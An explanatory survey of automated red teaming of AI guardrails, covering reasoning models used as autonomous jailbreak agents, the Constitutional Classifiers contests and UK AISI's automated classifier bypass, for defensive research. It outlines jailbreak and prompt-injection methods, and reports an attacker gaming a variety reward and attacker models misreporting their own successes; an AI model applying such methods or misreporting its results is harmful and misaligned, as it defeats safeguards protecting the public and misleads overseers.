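# Automated adversarial testing of AI guardrails by other AI systems: methods, standards and reporting

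## What automated adversarial testing of guardrails is

Automated adversarial testing of AI guardrails uses software, often another AI model, to attack an AI system and find where its protections fail. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. AI developers run these tests on their own chatbots and AI agents (systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web or running code). Security firms, academic researchers and government institutes run them too. The testers hope to find each weakness before someone who would misuse it does.

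### The guardrails around a deployed model

A commercial AI model usually has several protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups them by when they act. While building the model, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. Once the model is in use, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate AI model, can check requests or answers and block those it judges harmful. Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse in a user's activity so that the company can cut off that user. Agents may also run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach on the internet or on a computer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists much the same measures as "defense in depth", meaning that one layer may catch what another misses.

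Testers need to know how the layers interact. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, prompts to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, pass through classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building cutting-edge AI. When the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. A tester who asks Fable 5 a hacking question and gets a fluent, harmless answer therefore learns about the classifier and Opus 4.8, but perhaps not about how Fable 5 would have answered.

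A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its guardrails should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent reads and mistakenly obeys instructions hidden in a web page, email or file, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with it directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can both still consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, though developers have greatly increased the effort required.

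Guardrails also change, so a test result applies only to one version of a system with one set of settings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

### Red teaming, in security and in AI

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. The practice began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity and then AI (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). It is closely related to penetration testing in cybersecurity, in which authorised testers simulate a cyberattack on a network or application so that the owner can fix the flaws they find. An AI red team more often looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. Members of the public did this at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023,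 in what was then the largest exercise of its kind. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI red teaming has become too narrow because testers look for technical flaws in the model and neglect the hardware, networks and people around it.

A red team starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. It includes the attack budget, which is the queries, time, money and access the attacker is allowed. A system that resists a teenager with one free account may not resist a criminal group with a thousand accounts, so testing it against the teenager provides little evidence of how it would perform against the group.

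People began to automate this work because skilled testers are scarce, work slowly and miss things, and a company that updates its model every few weeks cannot hire them again for each update. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give cost, speed and inconsistency as the main limits of manual testing. Another reason is the welfare of the testers, who may spend their days drawing out distressing material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) mentions secondary trauma as one motive for full automation, but argues that relying too much on automation can erode the testers' agency, on which their expertise depends.

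Definitions of automated red teaming vary. *Reality Check* (2025) defines it as the automated generation of adversarial prompts or test cases, which covers only writing the attacks. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), AI models "serve as the red-teamers", typically by altering a set of starting prompts. Bengio and colleagues' glossary describes red teaming as done by "dedicated individuals or teams", but allows that AI systems may carry out a penetration test. In the fullest sense of the term, software, often another AI model, writes, runs and adapts the attacks.

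### Attacker, target and judge

Any test of a guardrail involves three roles. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) build all three into the jailbreak-testing part of their open-source toolkit, described in *Securing the AI Agent*. A harmless example shows what each role does.

An online shop might instruct its chatbot never to promise a refund more than thirty days after a sale, then ask a tester to try to get the chatbot to make such a promise. The attacker is whoever or whatever writes the messages to the chatbot. If a model writes them, the AI attacker is that model plus its instructions and tools. The target is the system under attack, which here consists of the chatbot, the shop's instructions, any classifier that screens the chatbot's replies, and the settings they all run with. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a person, a rule or another AI model.

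It can be hard for the judge to tell whether an attack has worked. Suppose the attacker writes that the coat arrived while its buyer was in hospital, and the chatbot replies that it is very sorry and will make sure the buyer is looked after. A rule that searches for the word "refund" would record a failed attack. An AI judge might record a success, and the shop's lawyer might want to read the rest of the conversation before deciding. The result is easier to judge if the shop turns the chatbot into an agent that reads returns forms and pays out money, and the tester hides a line in one form stating that a manager has already approved the claim. If the agent pays, the prompt injection has worked, and the judge can confirm this by checking the shop's accounts.

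The attack success rate, calculated from many such attempts, is the share of attack goals judged to have been met, under stated rules for counting attempts. If the tester sets forty goals (such as a refund on a worn coat, on a gift card, or on a purchase from last year) and the judge finds that ten were met, the rate is 25%. The definition includes the counting rules because a tester may allow one try at each goal or twenty. Srivastava and colleagues instead divide the number of jailbroken responses by the number of probes, or single test inputs. If the shop's tester made twenty tries at each goal and met each of the ten goals exactly once, their formula would give 10 out of 800, or 1.25%, from the same logs. They also warn that the rate is specific to a session and may differ on a second run.

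### Three kinds of automation

The simplest automated test replays a fixed set of prompts. A script sends each one to the target, stores the answer and passes it to the judge. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI, in which a range of models received 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) broke the rules on 44% of them, against less than 16% for each of the closed frontier models and less than 1% for the top two. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise builds a minimum standard around a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Fixed sets are attractive because every model faces the same questions. But the script cannot follow up a near miss, and a model that breaks the rules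 on few prompts from a known list may still be weak against others. OpenAI appears to think fixed tests are worth separating from other kinds, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for static jailbreak tests, multi-turn jailbreak tests and prompt injection.

A search program also uses the target's answers to decide what to send next. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes an evolutionary version, in which the program makes many small changes to a prompt, keeps the versions that did best, changes those again, and repeats. Against the shop's chatbot, it might send fifty rewordings of one refund request, keep the five that came closest to getting a promise, and generate fifty more from them. The program needs only a score for each reply. Other search programs use gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in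 the input would shift the model's output. These normally require access to the model's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial service lacks. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers concluded from their own work: "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

The third approach uses an AI attacker that plans and holds a conversation. The tester gives a language model a goal, and the model writes an opening message, reads the reply, works out what went wrong and tries something else. In the shop example, it might start with small talk about delivery times, find that the chatbot becomes more lenient when a customer is upset, and base its next five messages on that. By 2022, researchers were using one language model to write test cases for another. Later systems such as PAIR and TAP run the attacker in a loop. *Adaptive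 Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that this requires the attacker to develop and exploit its own tactics during the attack.

Some attackers are ordinary models given suitable instructions, and others are trained for the task. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes its own system for finding prompt injections, surveys several trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward each time an injection succeeds. In that work, when researchers added a reward for variety to stop the attacker from repeating a single trick, it tended to find ways to collect the reward without producing usefully different attacks. The best-known trained attacker is probably GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained by self-play, where models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI built it to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and judged it too effective to release, according to Constantin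 (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*.

Strictly speaking, a test is AI against AI only if an AI model chooses the next move in light of what the target did. Only the conversing attacker meets that definition. A script that replays a list does not, even if one model wrote the list and another marks the answers, and neither does an evolutionary search, which is an algorithm working on text. Many real systems are hard to classify. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a short rule picks one of five types of rewrite. Four times in five it reuses the type that has worked best so far on that category of prompt, and otherwise it picks at random. A language model then writes the text, a second model takes over from the second round if the first has not yet confirmed a failure, and the run stops after five rounds at most. AI models therefore write the attacks, but a partly random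 rule chooses the strategy. Both attacking models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could do in the same role.

### A written finding and a rate

A human red team usually gives the client a written report. For the shop, the team might explain that the chatbot promises late refunds to customers who mention a bereavement, include the conversation, estimate what this could cost, and suggest a fix. An expert's judgement of severity is a large part of what the client pays for. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, sets out eight phases of this work, ending with impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

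An automated test produces thousands of attempts and the rate at which they succeed. The shop might learn that 3% of 50,000 conversations, or 1,500, ended in a forbidden promise. Quite possibly no person has read any of those 1,500, and the judge will have flagged some of them by mistake. The conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, from a team that runs AI agents to continuously attack its own safeguard classifier, lists sorting out false alarms among the problems that machine-generated findings bring at volume.

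The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains to readers of company safety reports that expert and automated testing provide different information. Expert testers can find new lines of attack and subtle failures, but they work at small scale and generally don't aim for statistically representative results. Automated tests cover more ground and produce more reliable numbers, but may be worse at inventing new strategies. A count of harmful outputs should be read alongside the number of attempts, since 500 harmful outputs is a rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in ten million.

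This division is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. People can also produce attacks in large numbers. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a crowd-sourced competition in 2025 collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading AI models, and that the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Testers can also rate the severity of results from large automated tests. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back, reading the two scores together, and having cyber experts judge whether anything a coding agent built is dangerous.

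Whether the attacker is a person or a machine, readers need to know details such as who authorized the test, which version of the system was tested, and what the owner did about the result. Other details matter mainly when the attacker is a machine, including which model it was, how many attempts it had, which AI model judged the answers, and how much confidence in the guardrails a failed attack justifies. It is an open question whether automated testing therefore needs its own protocols, benchmarks and reporting norms, or whether the rules for human red teaming would be enough if testers applied them more carefully.

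## Reasoning models as attackers: the 2026 Nature Communications experiment

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which a language model wrote the test prompts instead of the human annotators who had usually done so. Two methods from 2023, PAIR and TAP, also used a language model to revise the prompts.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) both use an attacking model to write a prompt and a scorer to grade how close the target's reply came to the goal. The attacking model then uses the reply and the grade to revise the prompt, repeating the process until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. PAIR improves one prompt at a time, while TAP writes several variants at each step, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest.

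Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that the target in PAIR receives each revised prompt without the earlier ones, so the attacker can't win its trust gradually or build on an earlier answer. In their experiment, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, the attacker could hold a full conversation with the target, and a reasoning model planned the attack. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. The target could not see those steps.

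### Four attackers, nine targets, seventy requests

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B.

The researchers generated seventy harmful requests with Grok 3 and checked them by hand. Ten requests covered each of seven areas: violence, cybercrime, other crime, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. The researchers put each request in the attacker's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They also used this prompt to tell the attacker that it had several turns, how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion it might try. The target saw only the attacker's messages. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns without human help. The experiment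 produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages to targets.

Three language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) judged every reply on a harm scale from 0 to 5. The researchers reserved a 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow and counted only a 5 as a successful jailbreak, which is a strict standard. In the 2025 preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, they rescored the Gemini 2.5 Flash outputs on another group's similar scale, and the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. They could check only some of the harmful content for accuracy, so a few of the replies that scored 5 may give guidance that would not work.

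The attackers differed a great deal:

| Attacker | Requests that reached a 5 against at least one target | Average harm score, all turns | Refusals by targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.86%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had an answer. Gemini often thanked the target and sent no further requests. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more detail, which explains why its average is the highest although DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. Qwen3 235B often announced its tactics to the target, despite an instruction to hide them. It also sometimes confused the two roles and argued against the harmful request it was supposed to pursue.

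The targets differed just as much. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to 2 of the 70 requests (2.86%), Llama 3.1 70B to 23, o4-mini to 24, GPT-4o to 43, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 50 each, and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. These figures are rough because there were only 70 requests. The preprint's 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 72% for GPT-4o and 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### What the 97.14% counts

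The abstract gives an "overall jailbreak success rate across all model combinations of 97.14%". This can't be an average over the 36 pairings of attacker and target, because no attacker or target in the experiment had a rate above 90%.

The figure is 68 divided by 70. Hagendorff and colleagues explain that the method reached the highest harm score, 5, on all but two of the 70 requests. A request therefore counts as a success if any of the four attackers got a 5 from any of the nine targets on any of the ten turns, which gives each request 360 chances to succeed.

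The rates for single targets also pool results, on a smaller scale. GPT-4o's 61% means that for 43 requests, at least one of the four attackers got a 5 at some point. For Claude 4 Sonnet, we can estimate the success rate per conversation. The four attackers held 280 conversations with it and succeeded on two requests, so between two and eight conversations succeeded, or 0.7% to 2.9%.

Counting single replies gives much lower numbers in every area. Replies about cybercrime received the top score of 5 most often, in 7.89% of cases, and replies about drugs least often, in 2.31%. Each area has the same number of replies, so the share for the whole experiment must lie between those two figures. The low share also limits how reassuring the researchers' check on the judges is. The three researchers scored 100 random replies by hand and agreed closely with the AI judges' average scores, but that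 sample would probably include only two to eight top scores, and the headline result depends entirely on top scores. The three AI judges agreed only moderately with each other on exact scores.

Many accounts missed this distinction, partly because of the abstract's wording. The website Enterprise DNA reported that reasoning models can "autonomously jailbreak other AI models with a 97.14% success rate". The blog Failure First wrote that the models broke through guardrails "97.14% of the time across 25,200 test inputs", which would mean about 24,500 successful messages. The real number is between 580 and 1,990. An updated version of the research survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) also repeats the figure, calling it the "overall success rate".

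The 97.14% figure is useful for judging the risk from a person who wants a harmful answer and doesn't care which chatbot provides it. That person can try several and use the weakest, and DeepSeek-V3 alone complied with 63 requests. But the figure is a poor guide to how any one company's model would perform, since the same experiment found rates of 2.86% for one target and 90% for another.

### How much the reasoning contributed

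Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they gave each target the seventy requests directly, without an attacker. Average harm scores stayed below 0.6 for every model, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the maximum harm score to only three requests. So conversation with an attacker clearly made a difference. It is harder to say how much of that difference came from persuasion, because the direct test gave each target only one chance per request to produce a harmful answer, while the main experiment gave it forty.

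For the other control, the researchers replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and gave it the same instructions and ten of the requests. Only four of 900 replies scored a 5, and the average was 0.885. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate. That seems too strong, because one non-reasoning attacker tested on ten requests can't show that reasoning is necessary, though the result fits the view that it helps some models attack. Reasoning isn't sufficient either, since Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and averaged 0.55, below the control.

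The attackers' success also depended on the system prompt. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target appeared unable to succeed. The researchers had tuned the full prompt through extensive pretesting, and the attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion it suggested, with "little additional creativity". Flattery and rapport-building were the most common. Failure First is therefore wrong to say that the attackers had no further guidance. The attack ran without human help, but writing the prompt had taken considerable skill. This weakens the paper's claim that jailbreaking is now open to non-experts, though only until someone shares a working prompt.

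The researchers also tried a simple defence, a fixed instruction added to every message sent to the target. It told the target to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful material or escalated towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten requests, five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring reply, and the average score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate conversations the instruction would disrupt, and they don't report letting the attacker adapt to it.

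### The claim of "alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models get better at reasoning and strategy, they also get better at undermining the guardrails of other models, particularly older ones. They call this alignment regression. Progress in capability could then make models less safe overall.

The data can't establish this. The four attackers come from one period, so there are no successive generations to compare, and one of the four did worse than the non-reasoning control. The name is also slightly misleading, because no target's alignment got worse during the experiment. The unchanged targets faced attackers that were good at persuasion.

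Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets, using PAIR, TAP and two other methods on fifty requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84, which supports the first half of the regression claim.

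The second half fares worse, because stronger models were also harder targets. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two models. To express the gap, Panfilov and colleagues convert each exam score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtract the target's value from the attacker's. Their median fit across targets is then:

log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If an attacker scores 80% on the exam and a target scores 62%, the gap is about 0.9 and the formula predicts success on roughly 68% of requests. If the two models swap roles, the prediction falls to about 9%. For two equally capable models, it predicts 31%. These rates are for the best of up to 25 attempts with the best of the four methods, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

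On this evidence, alignment regression is a real danger for a model that stays in service without new protection while attackers improve. If targets improve as fast as attackers, the formula predicts no general decline. A target's resistance also depends on more than its capability. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their exam scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) finds a similar pattern for prompt injection within one model family, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 resisted better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano.

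### The models of late 2026

Every model in the *Nature Communications* experiment now has successors. The closest recent comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, in which Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco used TAP and PAP instead of free conversation, so the study isn't a replication. PAP rewords a request persuasively once and gets no feedback. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that it was.

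| Target | TAP | PAP | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Older attacks that disguise a request with codes or stock role-play succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts per model. The adaptive attacks still succeeded, usually within one or two revisions, and Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

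The newest of the three models did worst, which looks like a more literal regression. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, though. Franco used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to attack the first two models and a 27-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.8 to attack Fable 5.1. Both attackers had their refusals removed and were small next to the leading commercial models. The model that scored replies during the TAP search also changed. If Panfilov and colleagues are right about the capability gap, a stronger attacker would have succeeded more often, and the table's figures are closer to a minimum.

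A low success rate for one attack method also doesn't establish general resistance. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran thirty published attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Against GPT-5.1, TAP never succeeded, while the strongest attack succeeded 94% of the time and the average was 29.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which resisted the four reasoning models well, failed in 94% of cases against a different attack, described in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025). That study used other requests and another scoring procedure, but scoring alone can hardly explain such a large difference. New attacks also keep appearing, and *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports one that stays effective on leading commercial models where earlier methods "often degrade sharply".

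### What makes an AI attacker strong

General capability is the best-documented factor in attack success, but some kinds of capability seem to matter more than others. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with exam scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with scores in science and engineering. They suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, but note that the correlation doesn't prove it.

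Training a model specifically to attack other models can make up for a lack of general capability. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, attackers with only a billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning, have broken much larger models. OpenAI used the same approach on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (2026). Exam scores would badly underrate such attackers. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

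The harness, the software that assembles a model's prompts, passes messages and keeps track of the conversation, can matter as much as the model. Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, gave five attacking models the same instructions, tools and targets and ran each under two harnesses, for 1,000 runs in all. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) reports that the averages for the two harnesses were almost identical. Yet the model Kimi K2.6 won 22 times under one harness, where conversations averaged 14.3 turns, and once under the other, where they averaged one turn.

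Kimi did worse under the second harness because that harness uses Anthropic's message format, and the layer that translated it for other companies' models cut Kimi's attacks short. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, which needs no translation, did about equally well under both. Kimi's gap is thus mostly a compatibility fault, and probably an extreme case. For ordinary programming work, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of harness moved success rates by at most eight percentage points. But someone who tested a product with Kimi under the second harness would have concluded that the product was nearly unbreakable. The attacking models also mislabelled many of their own results, marking 303 attacks as successful when 155 of those had failed, and missing 30 that had succeeded.

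A larger budget helps the attacker, though longer attacks seem to help less than extra attempts. The attacker in *Agent Against Agent* succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of cases with one try and 42.9% with ten. By contrast, Hagendorff and colleagues saw no improvement when they allowed more than ten turns, and Franco found that later revisions added little. Extra attempts can also compensate for a weak scorer. Panfilov and colleagues switched the model that graded replies inside the loop. They found that a better grader helped to pick the most promising prompt but made almost no difference once all 25 attempts counted. Cost also limits what can be run. The harnesses in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* differed fortyfold in the cost of the text they processed, and Franco gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive.

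Finally, the attacking model has to comply with the instruction to attack. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried instruction-tuned models as attackers, and most refused. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned a plain refusal, which the program could not process, so the attack stopped. At other times it filled in the required form correctly but wrote nothing adversarial, and the two models chatted at length without an attack. The paper ended up using only Qwen3 models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to attack 25.27% of the time, and Qwen models did not show the problem. Even DeepSeek-R1, the most successful attacker in the *Nature Communications* experiment by the count of requests, sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after obtaining a harmful answer.

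Unless someone reads the conversation, a refusal of the second kind is recorded as a failed attack, which makes the target look safer than it is. Panfilov et al. and Franco avoided this by using attackers already retrained not to refuse.

That option complicates Hagendorff and colleagues' recommendation that developers train models to refuse to jailbreak other models. Such training would hinder people who attack through a company's own service, but a misuser who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals, as these researchers did. The training may also cause commercial models to refuse legitimate requests from safety testers who rely on them.

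## Human and automated attackers against the same guardrails

Human and AI attackers may each miss weaknesses that the other would find, even in a guardrail they manage to break. Checking this requires testing both kinds of attacker against the same defence, which few testers have done. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known case, although people and programs attacked different versions of them. In 2025, researchers from several AI companies made a closer comparison, using defences that other researchers had published. Gray Swan's recent contest for human red teamers did not include automated attackers, but its record of more than 270,000 attempts shows in detail what people can do against AI agents.

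### A public contest against Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards that check both the user's request and the model's answer. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic first invited independent testers to attack a prototype guardrail on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic reworked it and put a guarded model online for anyone to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025.

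The public contest had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours between them. For five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because its finder had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. The successful techniques included codes, role-play and harmless stand-ins for dangerous words. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in all.

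Two features of the contest made the attackers' job easier. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone misusing the model in earnest would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

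Anthropic also ran an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. About 440 prompts still got through, but this figure doesn't show whether any single technique would have gotten the model to answer all eight contest questions, which is what the people in the contest were trying to achieve.

Many accounts of the classifiers' strength rely on the figure of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, but later bounty programmes found more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes human attacks on four versions of the system, again with eight questions, this time about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper calls an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model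 would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that did this for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation: separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier: reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
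| Two-stage: a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for high-risk attacks |
| Production: adds a check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The newer versions seem stronger, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty terms along the way. The zero for the two-stage version covers only the bounty programme. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and help from automated tools.

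### The UK institute's automated search

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that a program had bypassed both Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the program searches by trial and error for text that stops a classifier from recognising a harmful request. The only feedback it needs is whether the classifier blocked each attempt.

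The search took 660,000 queries and about $330 against Anthropic's system, and 800,000 queries and about $210 against OpenAI's. Both jailbreaks also worked on questions about biological misuse that the program had not used in its search, so UK AISI counts them as universal.

UK AISI measured success by the share of specific technical details in the answers. This differs from an attack success rate, since an answer can score 40% without meeting the attacker's goal. On Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers added simple steps such as asking again. Taking the best of 50 tries at each question raised those averages to 39.9% and 80.4%. On GPT-5, the average was 75.6%, or 94.3% with the best of 50 tries.

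The full paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), specifies that the averages cover only non-empty responses, so an average over all attempts would be lower. The questions also differed between the two companies, so the higher score for GPT-5 doesn't mean that OpenAI's classifier was weaker.

The few hundred dollars covered only the cost of running the search. Developing it took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. The program also attacked only the classifiers. People had found a simple jailbreak to get past the underlying model's refusals. UK AISI regards getting past the refusals as much easier, but the complete attack still combined human and automated work.

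UK AISI ran the search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, the repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban. To make copying harder, UK AISI withheld some details of the method, the code and the successful attack text. It also told both companies about the results at least six weeks before publication.

Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack it knew of to beat Constitutional Classifiers without inside information such as the classifier's confidence scores. It also confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human examples. Both companies reproduced the attack and developed specific countermeasures.

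The $330 and the $55,000 that Anthropic paid its contest winners are only loosely comparable, because the two tests differed. The contestants attacked the February 2025 classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with questions about chemical weapons. The program attacked the late November 2025 classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, with questions about biological misuse. It probably did not face the production version in the table above, because Anthropic was still testing that version on real traffic in December. The prize money is also a poor measure of what the human attack cost, since most of the 339 participants were paid nothing.

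### Monitoring across many queries

The program's main weakness is how much traffic it generates. The average contestant in 2025 held about 900 chats, while the search of Anthropic's system took more than 700 times as many queries. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't use this difference. UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. Its researchers doubt that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the search is a general procedure that an attacker can rerun against an improved classifier.

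Monitoring of this kind should hinder a program more than a skilled person, who may need few attempts. But neither test measured how much it would help, since Anthropic did not intervene against its contestants and UK AISI's accounts were exempt. An attacker could also spread the queries across many accounts, which a company would have to recognise as linked. Davies and colleagues therefore say only that monitoring "may be able to detect" the pattern.

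### How long an expert needs

UK AISI also records how long its own experts take to break a model. In a talk on the red team's results, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). The team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with an already public jailbreak, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

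That UK AISI figure comes from a single pair of models and applies to biological misuse, where companies have invested heavily in protection. Davies also described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The team had broken every model it tried, and the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours among the latest models from different companies.

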